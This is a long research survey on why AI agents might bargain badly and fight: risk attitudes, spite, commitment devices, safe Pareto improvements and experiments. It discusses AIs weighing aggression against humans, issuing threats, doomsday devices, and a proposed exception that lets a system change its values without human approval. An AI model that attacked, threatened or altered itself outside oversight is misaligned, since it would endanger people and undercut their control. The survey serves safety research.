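*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) applied similar reasoning to conflict between AI systems and humans. Whether an AI attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Building systems whose demands humans could satisfy with few resources could therefore reduce the danger. Shulman later proposed risk aversion as a safety measure in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*.

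Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, calculates how much it would cost to get risk-averse AIs to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of seizing all the universe's resources would want more than half of them in return for cooperating. The paper recommends training AI systems towards the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α determines how risk-averse the AI is. Utility under this function never exceeds 1, so an enormous fortune is worth little more to the AI than a modest one. If α is 0.01 per dollar and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

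The same function would make an agent in the 80/20 game more cautious as the stakes rose. If each unit were worth $1, it would make the high demand when y was above 0.46. At $10 a unit, y would have to be above about 0.99. An opponent that knew this could safely demand 80, so an agent trained this way might avoid conflict mainly by accepting poor terms.

### A low subjective cost of conflict

A risk-neutral agent may still find conflict acceptable because it would lose little in a clash. If k is again each agent's payoff from a clash, the threshold for a high demand falls from 0.33 when k is 5 to 0.25 when k is 10, 0.14 when k is 15 and 0.06 when k is 18. The threshold reaches zero when k is 20, because a clash is then no worse than yielding.

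An agent's k can be high even if a clash destroys a great deal. For example, an AI system with secure backups might care little about losing machines or running copies. If both agents value a clash at 15 and correctly predict how often the other will yield, each yields one time in seven. They then clash in about 73% of encounters, compared with 44% in the original game.

As long as a clash is worth less than 50 to each agent, both would do better with an equal split, so they still have something to bargain over. If that value, k, is between 20 and 50, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which conditional promises can solve. If only one agent has little to lose from a clash and the other knows it, the other will accept 20 to avoid one.

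### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The target could be everyone, members of a particular group, or anyone who has wronged the agent. An agent that punishes others only to deter them is not spiteful in this sense.

A simple way to represent general spite is to subtract a fraction s of the other agent's payoff from the agent's own. Yielding to a high demand is then worth 20 − 80s, because the other agent gets 80 units. Clashing is worth 5 − 5s, which is better than yielding when s is above 0.2. A high demand is the best reply to a low one even without spite, so above this level an agent should demand high whatever it expects the other to do.

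Spite also narrows the bargaining range. In Fearon's example, a fight over $100 costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. The last column below shows the smallest share each agent would accept instead of fighting if both were equally spiteful.

| Spite (s) | High demand is better in the 80/20 game if y is above | Smallest acceptable share of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | $30 |
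| 0.1 | 0.19 | $34 |
| 0.2 | 0 | $37 |
| 0.5 | Always better | $43 |
| 1 | Always better | $50 |

When s is between 0.2 and 1, the 80/20 game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so even quite spiteful agents could avoid conflict if they could make binding conditional promises.

At s = 1, whatever pleases one agent displeases the other equally. An equal split and a clash are both worth zero to each agent. No outcome is better than the clash for both, so conflict is no longer inefficient and a better bargaining procedure cannot help them. If s is above 1 for both, they prefer the clash to an equal split.

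### Unforgivingness

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than settle for less than it demanded. If two such agents each demand 80 of the 100 units, they will fight, because no division can satisfy both. Clifton points out that they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

An ordinary agent that has committed to demanding 80 would rather have 20 than a clash, so it may welcome a way out if the other side turns out to have made the same commitment. An unforgiving agent would rather clash than settle for 20. It might accept a binding coin toss for the 80 units, but only if it would like getting its demand more than it would dislike settling for less.

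Unforgiving agents can fight even if neither is greedy. Two agents that each insist on 50 will never fight, but if one thinks 50 is fair and the other thinks it is owed 60, they will fight every time. An agent following the Fair Policy, by contrast, might refuse the demand for 60 in only about one case in five.

Clifton considers pure spite and complete unforgivingness unlikely, and treats them as the extremes of a spectrum. Milder versions matter more for the risk of conflict between AI systems, because they still allow a deal but make it harder to find.

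### How AI systems might acquire these preferences

Clifton argues that developers could produce spite unintentionally by selecting the agents that perform best relative to their opponents. An agent then has a reason to give up some of its own payoff if this makes its opponent lose more. In the 80/20 game, an agent facing an opponent that demands 80 gets 20 by yielding and 5 by fighting, so training on its own payoff would teach it to yield. Training on the difference between its payoff and its opponent's would teach it to fight, because yielding would leave it 60 behind and fighting would leave it level. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same concern about selection on relative performance, and about training agents to compete for a limited resource.

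This pressure should weaken in larger groups. If developers score an agent against the average of its competitors, harming one of four competitors counts a quarter as much as helping itself, so s = 0.25. With ten competitors, s falls to 0.1, and the agent will no longer demand high against an opponent that is certain to demand high. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) finds a similar pattern in an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game, where spite becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong.

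Spite can also spread when agents are selected only on their own payoffs, because it works as a commitment device. In a hypothetical population where everyone can recognize spiteful agents, selfish agents split equally with each other but give way to spiteful ones, while two spiteful agents always clash. If a spiteful agent gets 80 against a selfish opponent and 5 against a spiteful one, spiteful agents earn more on average than selfish ones until they make up two thirds of the population. Macé and colleagues note that this advantage depends on agents being able to observe each other's preferences, since a spiteful agent can't intimidate opponents who don't know it is spiteful.

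They describe two other routes. An AI trained to imitate people might learn to retaliate even when it gains nothing, as people do in economic games with partners they know they won't meet again. Training might also reward agents for a threat they never have to carry out. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no one betrays anyone, training never penalizes the punishment for being too harsh, and the agents may keep an unforgiving disposition that later proves disastrous.

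These arguments show that training could reward spiteful behavior, but not that a system would come to value harm for its own sake or keep that preference in new situations. Macé and colleagues are unsure whether developers could reduce spite in a system whose training had otherwise failed to give it the intended goals. They suggest selecting on absolute performance and removing zero-sum games from training, but developers would still want systems to punish some uncooperative behavior. An agent known to lack spite might also get worse offers, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

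### Risk attitudes measured in language models

Recent measurements give little sign that language models are strongly risk-seeking. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, then estimated the sure amount each model treated as equal to the gamble. That amount was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and about 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on this test. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly solve such problems by calculating the expected value. If so, the results may reflect the models' arithmetic more than any settled attitude to risk.

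Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. In gambles with an average value of $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average value to avoid the risk. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8% and the other two about 15%. Fitting a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion to the $10 million figures gives thresholds in the 80/20 game of about 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.79 for the other two, compared with 0.33 for a risk-neutral agent.

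Llama 4 Maverick was slightly risk-seeking when the tokens were for itself, valuing the gamble at 10.44. This would lower its threshold only to about 0.31. When the tokens were for a person, it became more cautious, as did four of the other eight models.

The tests offered hypothetical bets at stated, even odds. A bargaining agent has to estimate how likely its opponent is to yield, and may face a small chance of an enormous gain or loss. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict how a model acts as an agent. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) presents the more confident view that models have stable and distinctive attitudes to risk. But the effect of higher stakes suggests that a single measurement cannot describe a model's attitude.

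Developers may also be able to change these attitudes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if a written description of a risk-averse character were always in their instructions. All four could follow the description when it was in the prompt, but training instilled it much more fully in the two Gemma models than in the two Qwen models. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every item that tested for the intended degree of risk aversion, and all four shifted toward preferring immediate rewards. Risk attitudes are therefore trainable at this scale, but the results are too uneven to establish that a trained attitude would hold in a dispute with much higher stakes.

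### The search for spite in language models

The evidence on spite is thinner, partly because models' answers about social preferences are unstable. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave models a standard test of how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff, and the results changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options. But models told to adopt a more generous orientation generally cooperated for longer in a sequential game. An AI agent's instructions might therefore affect its spitefulness more than any default preference does.

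Tests like these may also fail to predict behavior in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 such tests with play in three games that set individual against collective interests. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict how models played, but a description fitted to play in one game helped predict play in the others. Researchers would probably learn more about how a model would bargain by studying it in bargaining games than by asking about its preferences.

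Some studies would miss spite even if it were present. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sorted models' reasoning in resource-sharing games by social orientation and found that GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini focused mostly on their own payoffs. But its categories left out the competitive orientation, in which an agent tries to maximize its lead over others.

In the closest available tests, a model can give up points to hurt someone who has behaved badly. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models could give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the earnings of a player who had divided 30 points. The paper reports that they put emotion before their own losses when enforcing fairness. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model that had given points to a partner and received none in return could give up 1 point for every 5 it removed from the partner. In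 the simple model of spite, that trade is worthwhile when s is above 0.2, the same threshold at which an agent in the 80/20 game always demands high.

A model that accepted a loss to harm its partner might be enforcing a norm of fairness or cooperation rather than acting out of spite. To detect general spite, researchers would have to offer the same trade after the partner had cooperated, when the model had nothing to punish.

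## Devices that could make peace the best choice in advance

Devices for avoiding conflict are useful only when the agents prefer some settlement to conflict. Most of the agents discussed so far do, but they may fail to reach one because of private information, an inability to commit to peace, or incompatible demands. Researchers have proposed devices for each of these problems. Agents have to decide whether to adopt a device before they know how the bargaining will go, so an agent may reject a device that would leave both better off because it hopes to win more without it.

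### Proving private facts

An agent that can prove what it knows may end up doing so even though nobody can force it to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981.

Suppose A and B divide $100 according to A's estimate of B's chance of winning a fight. A thinks this chance is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and B can prove the true figure at no cost.

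- If B never offered proof, A would estimate the chance at 0.5 and offer $50. A B with a chance of 0.7 would do better to prove it and get $70.
- A silent B must then have a chance of 0.3 or 0.5, so A offers it $40. A B with a chance of 0.5 proves it and gets $50.
- Only the weakest B now has any reason to stay silent, so A offers a silent B $30.

A therefore learns B's strength whether or not B reveals it, and private information can no longer cause a fight. Before B knows its own strength, it expects $50 on average whether or not it can prove that strength, so it would want to be able to prove it if this prevented even a few fights. But if B already knows it is weak, it would prefer that no one could prove anything.

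*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons why unraveling can fail. One is that A may not know whether B can prove its strength. If half of all Bs cannot, whatever their strength, a silent B might be a strong one without proof, so A raises its offer to silent Bs to $45. The weakest B then stays silent. A B with a 0.7 chance of winning but no proof will fight if fighting costs it less than $25.

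Disclosure can also be costly. In the worked case of private information, A demanded 0.65 of the prize, and B refused if its cost of fighting was below 0.15. If such a B could prove its cost, A would lower its demand just enough to leave B with what B expected from a fight. B would lose nothing by giving proof, and if every B with a cost below 0.15 did so, the chance of war would fall from 37.5% to zero. A would still demand 0.65 from a B that gave no proof, and that B would accept. But A would keep everything saved by avoiding war, so if giving proof cost B anything, B would fight instead. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations in which the side that learns the truth can take the whole surplus in this way. It finds that the informed side can be worse off in some equilibria than if it had no evidence to disclose.

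Proving one fact to a rival may reveal another. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could let inspectors confirm its military strength, but the inspectors would also learn which of its two sites is vulnerable. Suppose the country expects 0.6 from a war, and its rival would offer it the same amount after an inspection. The rival would not risk a sneak attack without knowing which site is vulnerable, but it would attack if it knew, and the country would lose 0.2. The country therefore refuses the inspection and fights.

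Clifton notes that unraveling would work here if the country could reveal its strength without its weak point, though it may be hard to limit what an inspector sees. AI agents might manage this by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a deal. He also thinks there may be fundamental limits, since the only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight may be to run simulations of what it would do that take a lot of computation.

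### Disclosure to a party that has bound itself

Another solution is for the country to admit inspectors only after its rival has bound itself not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this as a game in which each agent submits a device. The device determines what the agent does and whom it tells its private information, depending on the devices the others submit. If everyone submits the expected devices, they all reveal their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits something else, the others share their information only with each other and punish that agent.

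They prove that every feasible outcome is possible in equilibrium if it gives each type of each agent at least what that type could secure while the others were punishing it. This includes outcomes in which nobody ever fights. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agents have a common prior about one another's private information.
- They can prove their information and cannot fake it.
- They can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on the others' commitments.
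- They have a source of randomness that they all trust.
- They choose their devices independently, and each expects the others to choose the ones that the equilibrium requires.

The impossibility theorems about bargaining assume that agents cannot prove their types, so they do not apply when agents can. In the earlier example, two agents divide 100 units and a fight destroys 20. Two strong agents had to fight four times in seven to deter weak agents from claiming to be strong, but if they can prove their strength, they can split the units equally. This raises a strong agent's expected payoff from 52 to about 55, and weak agents lose nothing. Agents would therefore want this arrangement both before and after learning their own strength.

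Clifton concludes that if agents fail to disclose information conditionally, they must be unable to. This seems too strong, because the theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists but not that agents will choose it. Each could offer to reveal its information only on terms that the other rejects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code, which such commitments require. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities, and treat their result as an upper limit on what advanced agents could achieve.

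### Programs that read each other

Agents with no secrets may still need a way to commit to peace. Clifton suggests that two AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Some writers call this a value handshake. Both sides in the preventive war example would want this in advance, because it would let them enforce the permanent split they prefer to fighting.

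A conditional promise can also make peace the best choice in advance if each side can read the other's. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces to Schelling the idea of making one's choice depend on an opponent's, and credits the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with program equilibrium, which he introduced in 2004. In his version, players submit programs that read each other's source code and then act on the players' behalf.

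The 80/20 game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if a clash leaves each agent with 30 units instead of 5. Suppose both agents submit a program that demands low if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise demands high. The programs match, so both demand low and each agent gets 50. An agent that submitted any other program would face a high demand and get at most 30, so neither can gain by switching and the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

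An agent would also want this program ex ante. The program gets 30 against an opponent that always demands high, the same as the agent would get by always demanding high, and 50 against a copy of itself. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, an agent can see this by considering only the causal effects of its choice, because the programs read and respond to each other. But if a program requires identical code, even a trivial difference would lead to a clash. Later versions cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, or if it cooperates in a simulation.

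The same technique does not solve the original 80/20 game, in which a clash yields 5. One pair of programs can enforce a split of 50 each, another 80 for Alice and 20 for Bob, and a third the reverse. Each pair is an equilibrium, but Alice and Bob may submit programs from different pairs.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between Alice and Bob. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Alice thinks Bob's assistant probably chooses the second slot unless hers is certain to choose the first, in which case it chooses the first too. She has some reason to think so, because this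 policy gets Bob his favorite slot when the other assistant would yield and avoids a clash when it never would. Her best reply is therefore to program her assistant to always choose the first slot. If Bob thinks the same about Alice's assistant, he programs his to always choose the second, and they never meet.

### Graduated concessions

Yudkowsky's procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness deals with this kind of miscoordination. One agent first proposes the outcome it considers fair. If the other agent rejects that proposal, the first agent offers a series of outcomes that are each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent too. The other agent makes concessions from its own starting point until their proposals meet.

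Suppose Alice thinks a fair division of the 100 units is 50 each, while Bob thinks he should get 60. Each concession lowers the conceding agent's share by 2 units and the other agent's by 1. After ten concessions each, Alice's proposal has moved from (50, 50) to (30, 40), where the first number is Alice's payoff, and Bob's has moved from (40, 60) to the same point. They settle there and waste 30 units, whereas a clash would waste 90.

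The wasted units keep Bob from asking for more. If he started by claiming 70, they would meet at (10, 30), and he would get 10 units less. If he claimed 80, their proposals would not meet before Alice's payoff fell below the 5 she would get from a clash. The procedure can therefore resolve moderate disagreements about fairness but not extreme ones.

The procedure avoids many conflicts without rewarding greed when both agents have agreed to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that an agent might still refuse to join, and gives the example of a bargain between Friendly, an AI that shares human values, and Clippy, an AI that does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a costly fight. If Clippy joins, Friendly will know that the worst conflict has been ruled out and may demand more.

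Suppose Clippy thinks there is an 80% chance that Friendly will give way to a demand for 80 units. Without the procedure, the demand is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 5 = 65 to Clippy. If joining the procedure guaranteed Clippy 30 units whenever Friendly stood firm, and Friendly's behavior stayed the same, the demand's value would rise to 70. But if joining made Friendly give way only half the time, the value would fall to 55, and Clippy would opt out.

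Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins than if Clippy opts out. To trust that promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out. This may be harder to verify than other commitments because it concerns a situation that never happens.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studied a related case, in which people send delegates to bargain for them and cannot assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. They defined a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the delegates would have bargained. For example, two parties on the verge of war could tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, which avoids the losses of fighting.

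In the 80/20 game, suppose both agents arrange for a clash to destroy less, so that each gets 18 from it instead of 5. If neither changes its demands, each gets 13 more from every clash and the same as before otherwise. But a milder clash makes a high demand more attractive. The table compares agents that keep making high demands two thirds of the time, as in the original equilibrium, with agents that recalculate and correctly predict each other.

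| Each agent's payoff from a clash | Average payoff if demands stay the same | High demand is better if y is above | Chance of a clash after recalculating | Average payoff after recalculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 1/3 | 44% | 30 |
| 18 | 35.8 | 1/16 | 88% | 21.9 |
| 20 | 36.7 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

If a clash yields 18 units instead of 5 and the agents adjust how they bargain, they clash so often that each ends up with about 8 units less than in the original game. The improvement is therefore safe only if both agents bargain as if a clash still yielded 5.

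In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that aims to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The agenda emphasizes that agents using this approach do not have to agree on what is fair, and that neither loses bargaining power, because each makes the same demands as before. One version is simulated conflict, in which agents bargain as usual but honor the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree.

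Another version, a surrogate goal, protects an agent against threats. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's servers unless A pays, and B would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat. A could design its successor to also dislike something harmless, such as simulations of clouds, and to give in to threats to run them exactly as often as it gives in to threats against the servers. If B would lose only 9 units by running the simulations, it will prefer to make that threat. Then if the successor refuses to pay, B runs the simulations and A's servers survive. If the successor gave in less often to threats about clouds, B would go back to threatening the servers, and if it gave in more often, A would attract more threats.

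*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), a Cooperative AI Foundation talk by Nathaniel Sauerberg, describes the general aim as a commitment that keeps the game strategically equivalent to the original but improves the payoffs.

Oesterheld has pointed out that even if a safe Pareto improvement is better than an agent's default strategy, some third strategy might be better still. In the 80/20 game, an agent that expects its opponent to bargain as if a clash were worth 5 would want to recalculate in secret and make high demands more often. An agent would want a safe Pareto improvement in advance only if it could trust the other side not to do this.

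### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether agents would adopt such improvements on their own, without first agreeing to do so. They consider agents that assign probabilities to each other's programs and maximize expected utility. Each can submit a renegotiation program, which is built around a default program and works as follows:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, it does whatever its default program would do.
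2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both used their defaults.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part of the improvement. Otherwise, it keeps to the default outcome.

The two assistants that failed to arrange a meeting could use such programs to fall back on the third slot, which is worth 1 to each. The improved outcome need not be peaceful. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI agents dispute how much influence each will have over a successor's values. One demands half, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs have them struggle for control without using a doomsday device.

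An agent can add renegotiation to its default program without risking a worse outcome only if other programs do not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. In that case, the outcome stays the same if the other program does not propose the same improvement, and both agents benefit if it does. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain there is no such punishment, and that an agent will renegotiate if it expects to do equally well either way.

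The agents might still propose different improvements. If both demand 80, Alice might propose replacing the clash with 70 units for herself and 30 for Bob, while Bob proposes the reverse, which recreates the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its set. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both agents.

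### A limit on losses

These more flexible programs can guarantee each agent at least its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least, which is 20 units in the 80/20 game. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents have no reason to refuse this minimum.

Alice can secure her part of this guarantee by adding to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly 20 and herself at least 20. If Bob adds the corresponding outcomes, both sets contain (20, 20). Alice's offer doesn't encourage Bob to hold out, because it gives him no more than he would get by conceding. If she also offered him 40, he could reject her preferred terms to be sure of getting 40.

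The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs, and choose those programs independently. Each must be certain that the other will not respond to the additional outcomes by offering worse terms. Under the rule for picking an outcome, adding outcomes that both agents prefer must never leave either worse off. The agents have to agree on this rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this need not cause another dispute, because an agent can adjust its set of outcomes to offset any disadvantage. They compare agreeing on the rule to agreeing on a programming language.

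The guarantee is weaker when agents can make more extreme demands. If each agent could demand all 100 units, its least preferred efficient outcome would give it nothing. A clash that gave each agent 5 units would be better than that, so the guarantee would not help. It would still help if each agent lost 100 units in a clash, because it would reduce that loss to zero. The guarantee therefore mainly protects agents from clashes that are worse than surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher minimum is possible in general, because agents can hold beliefs that give them no reason to offer more.

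The agenda describes several weaknesses in the 2024 result. Agents might decide how much to demand based simply on whether the other agent uses safe Pareto improvements. An agent that rejects them could then bargain harder against one that uses them, which the proof rules out by assumption. DiGiovanni also credits Lukas Finnveden with finding a flaw in the algorithm. As written, Alice's program offers Bob the fallback even if he renegotiates more aggressively, so he has little to lose by trying. Withdrawing the fallback from an opponent that does this would probably fix the flaw, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed this formally.

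The assumption that agents choose independently may be less of a problem, since unpublished work at the center suggests that the main argument does not need it. But an agent that announces its commitment first might change the other's choice, and the published proof does not cover that case.

### How agents could fail to adopt these improvements

DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident. An agent may worry that if it is willing to take part, others will demand more, whether or not they take part themselves. Even if an improvement leaves all demands unchanged, an agent that expects it to make a clash less harmful might choose a higher demand in the first place, much as an insured driver might take more risks. In the bottom row of the table, two agents that both expect a clash to give them 20 will demand high and get 20 each,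 less than the average of 30 in the original equilibrium.

The agenda considers two conditions that an agent might require of its counterpart. Participation independence means that the counterpart makes the same demand whether or not the agent takes part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means that the counterpart demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the agent would not take part. Suppose Bob demands 60 units whether or not Alice takes part, but would have demanded 50 if he had known from the start that she would not. He satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence, because he raised his demand in expectation of the protection. The agenda leaves open which condition agents would insist on. When agents choose their programs independently, the programs automatically satisfy participation independence, but this does not prevent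 the overconfident demands in the bottom row.

If agents need foreknowledge independence, they may have to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. An agent has a reason to keep its demands moderate if it still cares about the threats it might face, but not if it sets those demands knowing that future threats will fall on something harmless.

AI systems could also lose the ability to use these improvements. For example, developers might prohibit a system from changing its values without human approval, to keep it from becoming dangerous. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human. Early systems might also make crude commitments that their successors cannot undo,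 or a conflict might break out before anyone puts an improvement in place.

The center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or make clear mistakes when reasoning about them. It also wants to persuade AI companies to keep these improvements possible where doing so takes little effort, and to measure which parts of the research AI systems can do reliably. DiGiovanni acknowledges that results from current models may not apply to later ones, and that attempts to change how models bargain could have harmful side effects.

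### When better commitments make conflict worse

Nearly all of these devices require agents to make credible commitments, but agents that can do this can also commit to incompatible demands before either can verify the other's. Clifton suggests that agents could also commit to trying a second bargaining process if their demands clash, and a third if that fails. Renegotiation programs use a similar idea. Clifton also warns that small improvements in credibility could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect credibility would eliminate some of its causes, and says that unpublished modeling at the center supports this.

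Threats illustrate how this could happen. Suppose B gains 20 units if A gives in to a threat, and loses 10 if A refuses and B has to carry it out. If A gives in 30% of the time, B loses an average of 1 unit per threat, so it makes none. If B's threats become more believable and A gives in half the time, B gains an average of 5 units per threat. B will then make the threat whenever it can and carry it out half the time. If B's threats were so believable that A always gave in, B would never have to carry one out, but A would lose out every time.

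## Evidence from experiments with people and AI models

So far, the case that agents may rationally risk conflict has rested mainly on theoretical models and a few historical wars. In an experiment, researchers can choose the payoffs, control what each side knows and decide whether promises bind, then count how often bargaining fails. If the bargainers miss a deal that both preferred, the outcome was inefficient ex post. Judging whether their choices were good ex ante also requires knowing what each bargainer believed and wanted.

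Suppose researchers pay two people a dollar a unit to play the 80/20 game, and both demand 80. If each thought the other had more than a one-in-three chance of yielding, demanding 80 was the better choice. If each thought the chance was only one in five, demanding 80 was a mistake for anyone who cared only about expected earnings, but it could still have been reasonable for someone who liked gambling.

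Researchers can also compare a player's choice with how the other players actually behave. If only a quarter of players yield, demanding 80 earns $23.75 on average, while a low demand earns $27.50. A new player who demands 80 may have misjudged the others, but one who still demands it after many rounds is either failing to learn or pursuing something other than money.

### Promises that do not bind

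Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested both of Fearon's main causes of war on students from MIT and Harvard. Two players, A and B, divide 10 units in two stages. In the first stage, A demands a share and B either accepts or fights. A fight leaves each player with 3 units. If B accepts, power shifts towards A, so a fight in the second stage would leave A with 5 and B with 1. Nobody receives any units until the end.

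In some rounds, A had to keep its first demand. A selfish A would then demand 7, and B would accept the remaining 3 because it could get no more by fighting (the model assumes that an indifferent player accepts). In other rounds, A could change its demand after power had shifted. It could then claim 9, because B could by then get only 1 by fighting. If B foresees this, it will fight at once and get 3, even though an equal split would have given each player 5.

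Removing enforcement sharply increased the rate of conflict, as the model predicts, and the effect persisted over repeated rounds. Half the participants played five rounds with enforcement and then five without, and the rest did the reverse, so differences between people cannot easily explain the result.

B's decision to fight still depends on what it expects from A. Suppose B thinks A will offer an equal split in the second stage with probability q and will otherwise leave B with 1. Accepting is then worth 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 if q is above one half. Fighting is a good choice if B doubts A's generosity, but a mistake if B has good reason to think most people in A's position would be fair. The rise in conflict shows that participants responded to the commitment problem, but not that each of them judged it correctly.

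### The missing effect of private information

Quek also varied what the players knew about each other's costs. Some players knew that fighting cost both sides 2 units. Others knew only their own cost and believed that the computer had drawn their opponent's at random from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Conflict was about equally common in the two groups.

This looks like evidence against the calculated risk described by Fearon, but the design made such an effect hard to detect. To keep the groups comparable, everyone's cost was in fact 2. With enforcement, an A that doesn't know this faces the following choice:

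| A's demand | Chance of a fight, as A sees it | A's expected payoff | Does a B with a cost of 2 fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 | No |
| 6 | 20% | 5.4 | No |
| 7 | 40% | 5.4 | No |
| 8 | 60% | 5.0 | Yes |
| 9 | 80% | 4.2 | Yes |

A's best demands are 6 and 7. Both seem risky to A, which has to allow for a B that would rather fight, but every B in the experiment would do at least as well by accepting. Without enforcement, B should fight whether or not it knows A's cost. So if everyone had followed the model exactly, private information would not have changed the number of fights in either condition.

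Fights over fairness could also have hidden a small effect. When A demands 7, B loses nothing by refusing, while A loses 4 units, so a B that resents the demand can easily punish A. In his review of earlier bargaining experiments, Quek notes that support for particular equilibrium predictions is sometimes weak, but that breakdowns are generally more common when one side knows more than the other. His own null result is a poor reason to discard that finding.

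### Higher stakes and longer relationships

Students playing for a few dollars may behave differently from states or AI agents with much more to lose. Quek argues that his experiment may understate the commitment problem because the stakes were small, and people are likely to be less trusting when a broken promise could lead to deaths. He also finds the same problem behind Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, after an American oil embargo threatened its future strength.

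High fighting costs can also discourage war. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that they almost eliminated wars caused by a shift in power when the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. An early offer can help if the other side gets to keep it. The MIT and Harvard game did not allow such a payment. If it had, A could have prevented war by giving B slightly more than 2 units before power shifted. Together with the 1 unit it could secure later, B would have had more than the 3 it would get from fighting, and A would have kept nearly 7 instead of 3. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an unsolved commitment problem, but provides little evidence of how often they would find a way around one.

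A longer relationship does not necessarily reduce conflict. Quek describes an experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas in which the winner of an early conflict received additional payoffs in later rounds. People fought more often when the game was more likely to continue. This is consistent with rational play, since an advantage is worth more the longer it is likely to last.

### Stubborn demands

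The students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment could bind themselves to a minimum share, and they mostly settled on equal splits. People may be less accommodating when they can benefit from a reputation for stubbornness. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested this in *Bargaining and Reputation*, using a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000). Some bargainers in the model never lower their demands. Others can concede, but they may gain by pretending to be obstinate because their opponents can't tell which kind they face.

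Suppose two flexible bargainers each demand 80 of 100 units and wait for the other to give in. A bargainer that concedes gets 20 units, and delay reduces the value of any agreement by 10% a month. By waiting a month, a bargainer loses about 2 units, but it gains 60 if the other side concedes. It is indifferent between waiting and conceding if the other side has about a 3.3% chance of conceding each month. If both concede at that rate, the dispute lasts 15 months on average. If each had demanded 60 instead, the rate would be 20% a month and the average delay two and a half months. In both cases, a bargainer can expect to get no more by holding out than by conceding immediately.

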